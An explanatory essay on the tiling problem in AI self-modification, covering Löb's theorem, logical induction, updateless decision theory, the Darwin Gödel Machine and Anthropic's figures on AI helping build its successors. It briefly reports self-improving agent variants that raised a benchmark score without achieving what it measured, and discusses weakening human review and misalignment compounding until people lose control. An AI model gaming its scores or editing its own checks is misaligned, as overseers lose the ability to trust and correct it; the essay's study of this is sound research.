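The difficulty is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ proves $\varphi$". For any $T$ that includes basic arithmetic,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

A consistent proof system $T$ cannot include the principle that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem says that $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", written $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, only if it can prove $\varphi$ itself. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ amounts to the claim that $T$ never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that $T$ is consistent. If $T$ proved its own consistency, it would therefore also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

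For the robots, let $S(b)$ mean "if the second robot does $b$, no vase breaks". The obstacle then follows in five steps:

1. The first robot may build the second only if $T$ proves that doing so is safe.
2. It can't foresee which action the second robot will choose, so $T$ has to prove that whichever action $b$ the second robot takes, $S(b)$ is true.
3. The first robot knows only that the second will have found a proof of $S(b)$ in $T$. So $T$ has to prove $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$ for every $b$.
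4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves $S(b)$ for every $b$, including throwing a vase down the stairs.
5. A sound proof system proves no such thing. So $T$ can't prove what step 3 requires, and the first robot can't build the second.

Under this theorem, an agent that acts only on proofs can't approve a successor on the general ground that the successor will act only on proofs in the same system. It may still approve a successor whose actions it can check one by one, or one that uses a weaker system. If $T$ is sound, the second robot will never break a vase, but the first robot can't prove this and so refuses a harmless upgrade. The first robot would have the same trouble trusting proofs that it will find itself tomorrow.

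The proof of Löb's theorem shows which assumptions the obstacle depends on. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and let $L$ be a sentence that means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$". If $T$ proved $L$, it would also prove that it had proved $L$, and so would prove $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this argument itself, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$. Together with the assumption, this gives $\Box L \to \varphi$, which is what $L$ means, so $T$ proves $L$. It therefore also proves $\Box L$, and from that it proves $\varphi$.

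*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the three rules this argument uses: whatever the system proves, it also proves to be provable; it can prove that this first rule holds; and it can prove that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B. The paper shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once they allow sentences like $L$. It offers two logics that avoid this. Any such logic must drop or weaken at least one of the three rules, because the argument is valid whenever all three hold.

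### Weaker successors and restricted successors

The simplest way round the obstacle is to start with a stronger system. Let $T_1$ be $T$ plus the axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true. A robot that uses $T_1$ can approve a successor that uses $T$, but not one that uses $T_1$, so its successor must be weaker. If $T_2$ extends $T_1$ in the same way, and so on, a robot that starts with $T_{100}$ can have a hundred generations of descendants, each able to prove slightly less than its maker. The hundredth uses $T$ and can't approve another like itself.

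Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes two constructions in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes these constructions as clever but with a "nonstandard flavor". A related method, parametric polymorphism, replaces the number of remaining generations with a symbol, κ, whose value the agents never learn. Each act of trust lowers κ by one, but because κ could be any number, every generation can use the same rules. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* replies to readers who thought such a sequence must eventually stop when some agent discovers that κ has run out. No agent ever discovers anything about κ, so the agents can always build another and can prove this.

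These agents are satisficers, which take any action they can prove is good enough. The same discussion describes the next kind of agent known to tile, a "meliorizer", which looks for provable improvements on some fallback plan. Neither kind finds the best available action.

Too much trust in successors is also dangerous. Yudkowsky illustrated this with what he called the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants somebody to press a button at some point, no matter when. If the agent can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it has no need to press the button itself. But the successor can reason the same way about its own successor, and so on, so nobody ever presses it. A proof system for self-modifying agents therefore has to permit enough trust for agents to build successors, but not so much that they approve a chain in which nothing gets done.

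*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting what the successor may do instead. If the successor can only think, the original agent doesn't have to accept all its future actions in advance. It can consider each conclusion as it arrives, and that kind of trust is easier to justify. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean that some parts of its source code are off limits. This is practical, but the protected parts never improve, and an agent intelligent enough to improve everything else may want to improve them too.

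### Trust without certainty

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The problem arises when a robot claims that its successor's proofs are certain to be right, and a robot that is only 99.9% sure hasn't claimed that.

An agent can also contradict itself when it assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Let $X$ be the sentence "the probability of $X$ is less than 0.5". If an agent gives $X$ a probability of 0.3 and knows that it does, it knows that $X$ is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gives $X$ 0.7, it knows that $X$ is false and should give it 0. In the same year Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed that an agent can avoid the contradiction if it knows its own probabilities to any desired accuracy but never exactly. It then gives $X$ a probability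 of exactly 0.5 but cannot tell whether that probability is above or below 0.5. They proved that such a set of probabilities exists, but not that a computer could calculate it.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A computer can run it, at least in principle. Classical arguments for the laws of probability rely on the fact that if your probabilities break the laws, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that you will accept and are certain to lose money on. But this tests your rationality only if he knows no more than you do, and in mathematics somebody who has done a longer calculation can always win.

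Garrabrant and colleagues therefore asked for less. They imagined a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a true statement is eventually worth $1 and its price is the probability that the statement is true. Prices must be set so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market keeps pricing statements of the form "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of these statements are true, so a trader who sells one share in each makes an average of about 10 cents per share. The price has to move towards 10 cents to stop these profits from growing forever.

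A market like this learns to trust its own later prices. If it learns that it will give some statement a probability above 90% after another year of calculation, its probability today is also at least about 90%. It also comes to assign a high probability to the claim that its axioms produce no contradiction within any given number of symbols. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it restricts what a system can prove about itself and the market is only assigning a probability.

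Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run. The market may be badly wrong at any particular time, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Logical induction also describes how to form beliefs but not how to act on them, so it isn't enough by itself to determine whether an agent will change its goals.

### Agents that have no wish to change themselves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. In the paper, one version of an agent trusts a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify the later one, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions trust later ones to keep those properties.

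Even an agent with stable goals can have a reason to rewrite the way it makes decisions. In one thought experiment, a being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it asks you for $10. If it lands tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, someone who would pay can expect to gain $45 ($0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 10$). But agents that follow either of the two most popular decision theories refuse to pay once they see heads, because paying then only loses them money. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to turn itself into one that pays.

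Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. An agent that follows it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. Demski and colleagues proved tiling theorems for two versions of the theory.

In the later version, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start, with a response to every possible observation. The short proof assumes that the world rewards agents only for what they do, not for how they think. Every plan that includes self-modification then has an alternative with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the result shows little about trust, because the agent decides everything in advance and never has to rely on later decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had argued that a tiling theorem must allow for a successor whose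 choices nobody can predict, a requirement they named after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

In the earlier version of the theory, the agent makes one choice at a time, which is more realistic but leads to coordination problems. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button, then loses its memory and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability $q$ to having chosen red the other time, the expected value of pressing red is $5q$ dollars and that of pressing green is $10(1-q)$ dollars. It will press red if $q$ is above two thirds, although pressing green both times would earn more. An agent that could end up pressing red for this reason has a good reason to rewrite itself.

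Demski and colleagues still proved, under five assumptions, that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption rules out traps like the buttons. Another lets each self-modification change only one response to one observation, so that no modification can set off others. They seem most worried by the assumption that the agent can estimate how good a future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew what the choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

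They call the limits on self-modification severe and think the theorems are far from providing significant practical advice. Some limits will probably remain. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was wise, because it will never have seen all the consequences. The theorems also exclude only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself.

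*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, weakens the chess assumption. The notes prove that if the agent's estimate of a future choice is off by at most $\varepsilon$, no self-modification looks better to it by more than $\varepsilon$. But the agent will reliably resist a tempting modification only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as it learns, and the error has to be small for every modification it might consider, not only on average.

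Demski and colleagues hope that some version of logical induction will eventually supply the realistic account of reasoning that their proofs lack. One problem is that an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Another is that the agent cannot reason directly about all of its current beliefs at once. At any moment the inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to. They describe a proposal by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this second problem, and they conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough for a better theorem, though they expect that theorem to be "still woefully unrealistic".

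All these theorems are about agents that stay roughly as capable as they were. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder case, in which an AI has to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful. This can go wrong even if the successor isn't malicious, because the AI has to specify a goal that the successor will pursue in ways the AI can't understand.

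### Why MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI meant Löb's obstacle to be a simple case in which people could see that they didn't yet understand how an agent can trust itself, and never presented the tiling work as a blueprint. In an imaginary dialogue from 2018, Yudkowsky compared the work to asking how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle the Earth. Nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon, but engineers who can't answer that question don't understand orbits well enough to aim a rocket.

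By then MIRI had put much of its effort into other research, which it began in 2017 and mostly kept private. In December 2020 Malo Bourgon, who later became its chief executive, reported that this newer research had largely failed, meaning that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would focus on policy and public communication. It thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. The team that had continued theoretical work like tiling left later that year to work independently.

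MIRI changed its strategy mainly because it thought time was short. It had not shown that stable self-modification was impossible or that people could never understand it. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected people to be able to do almost anything in 200 years, but by 2024 MIRI thought they had far less time than that. The change is evidence that capable researchers made slow progress with small resources. A few mathematicians working for about a decade is a small effort compared with what people have put into machine vision.

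Critics doubted the programme itself, but reviewers' verdicts depended a good deal on which paper they read. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to found, asked outside experts to review several of MIRI's papers. It described the work they discussed as comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it thought the subject was neglected. The following year it awarded $3.75 million over three years, after a machine learning researcher whom it considered outstanding wrote a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction.

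Another objection is that the theory studies the wrong kind of agent. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that work of this kind assumes intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, as motion does, and he doubted that it has one. If intelligence is more like what a neural network knows about cats and dogs, we may learn little about real agents from theorems about ideal ones. Other critics said that an agent need not have logic at its core. People can use mathematical proofs even though their thinking isn't based on them, and they trust their own reasoning because it has usually worked.

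That is a fair description of people and trained networks, and it avoids Löb's theorem. But it replaces the proof with a record of past success, and Yudkowsky's original complaint was that such a record is weak evidence about an agent that has just become much more capable. Demski concedes part of the critics' point by moving from proofs to probabilities, but still tries to keep a guarantee.

### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

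In 2003, before the tiling problem was posed, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its surroundings, its own code and the reward it should maximise. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would lead to more expected reward than continuing to search. The program makes the rewrite as soon as it finds such a proof. It can change any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

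Schmidhuber argued that such a machine can't get stuck with a mediocre rewrite, because the proof must show that making the change now is better than waiting for a better one. But this holds only relative to what the axioms can prove. The machine ignores any improvement it can't prove, and such proofs are hard to find for realistic programs in realistic environments. To replace its proof searcher, it must also justify trusting the new searcher's results, which raises the problem of Löb's theorem again. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version remained out of reach until capable language models arrived. Even then, researchers made it feasible by dropping the requirement for proof.

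*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests its rewrites instead. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed. In each round the system picks parents from an archive of the agents it has kept, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. Each parent examines records of its own failures, then proposes and makes a change to its program. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive only if it runs and can still edit code.

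Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and started making several attempts at a problem and choosing among them. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only its current best agent would have discarded them.

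These gains from self-modification are real but limited in kind. The same language model solved more tasks because it had better tools, and the agents were selected for coding ability, which an agent also needs to edit itself. An agent that gets better at planning holidays wouldn't get better at rewriting its code. The best score in an archive of many agents also probably overstates that agent's ability slightly, as the winning score in any large contest would. Some variants also raised a score without achieving what it was supposed to measure.

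The experiment provides little evidence about whether goals survive self-modification. The agents didn't choose what to aim for, because the researchers used a benchmark to decide which agents stayed in the archive. The agents also couldn't edit the archive or the procedure for choosing parents. This restriction resembles the advice in *Paradoxes of rational agency* to put part of the source code off limits. The paper on the experiment leaves lifting the restriction to future work.

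Several later systems changed what the search selects for or what it can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well all its descendants perform. Suppose agent A solves 40% of its tasks but its descendants average 30%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 45%. Other things being equal, the original system would tend to choose A as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would choose B. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task instead of evolving over generations.

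Hyperagents goes further by letting agents edit the procedure that produces the edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that it and a related system, Gödel Agent, have improved performance in more than one domain. DiscoRL had already shown that a search can find a learning rule, but it froze the rule before using it. An agent that can edit its own editing procedure is closer to the mind Yudkowsky imagined in 2013, and it lacks one of the protections that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept.

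### How far AI systems build their successors

Companies that develop large language models now use them for much of the work of making the next ones. The best-documented case is Anthropic, though almost all the evidence is the company's own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that AI systems can't yet design and develop their successors by themselves and may never do so, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

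By May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the best model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

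Claude does best when people have already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so this result is not a reason to expect a 52-fold speedup in real training, but the comparison between models is fair.

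A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The strong model's score under this supervision was compared with the weak model's own score and with the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those two scores were 60% and 80%, reaching 70% would close half the gap. Two researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

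Choosing what to work on is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher took an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, in which the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models can often help a researcher who is about to make a poor choice, but they are not generally better at directing research.

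These figures all measure ability: how much code the models write, how fast it runs, and how often their suggestions are good. They don't measure whether a model that helps to build its successor passes on the goals that people wanted it to have. The tiling problem is about passing on goals, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's robot has an explicit goal that it can copy into its successor word for word. Claude has no line of code that states its goal. Its behaviour comes from weights that a learning algorithm set, and each new model gets its own weights from a new round of training. Even a perfect tiling theorem for agents with explicit goals therefore wouldn't apply to Claude directly.

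For now, people can compare each new model with the last and change the training if they dislike the result. That check is becoming harder. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company now has Claude review every proposed change before it goes in. When Anthropic applied this reviewer to past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it still missed about two thirds of them. A gradual change in a model's goals is also much harder to recognise than a mistake in a program.

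Anthropic says it is least certain about how alignment would work if AI systems built their successors without people. The models might find solutions that people haven't, or be wise enough to stop. But it also says that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. People may be unable to build the tools to tell which of these was happening, it says.
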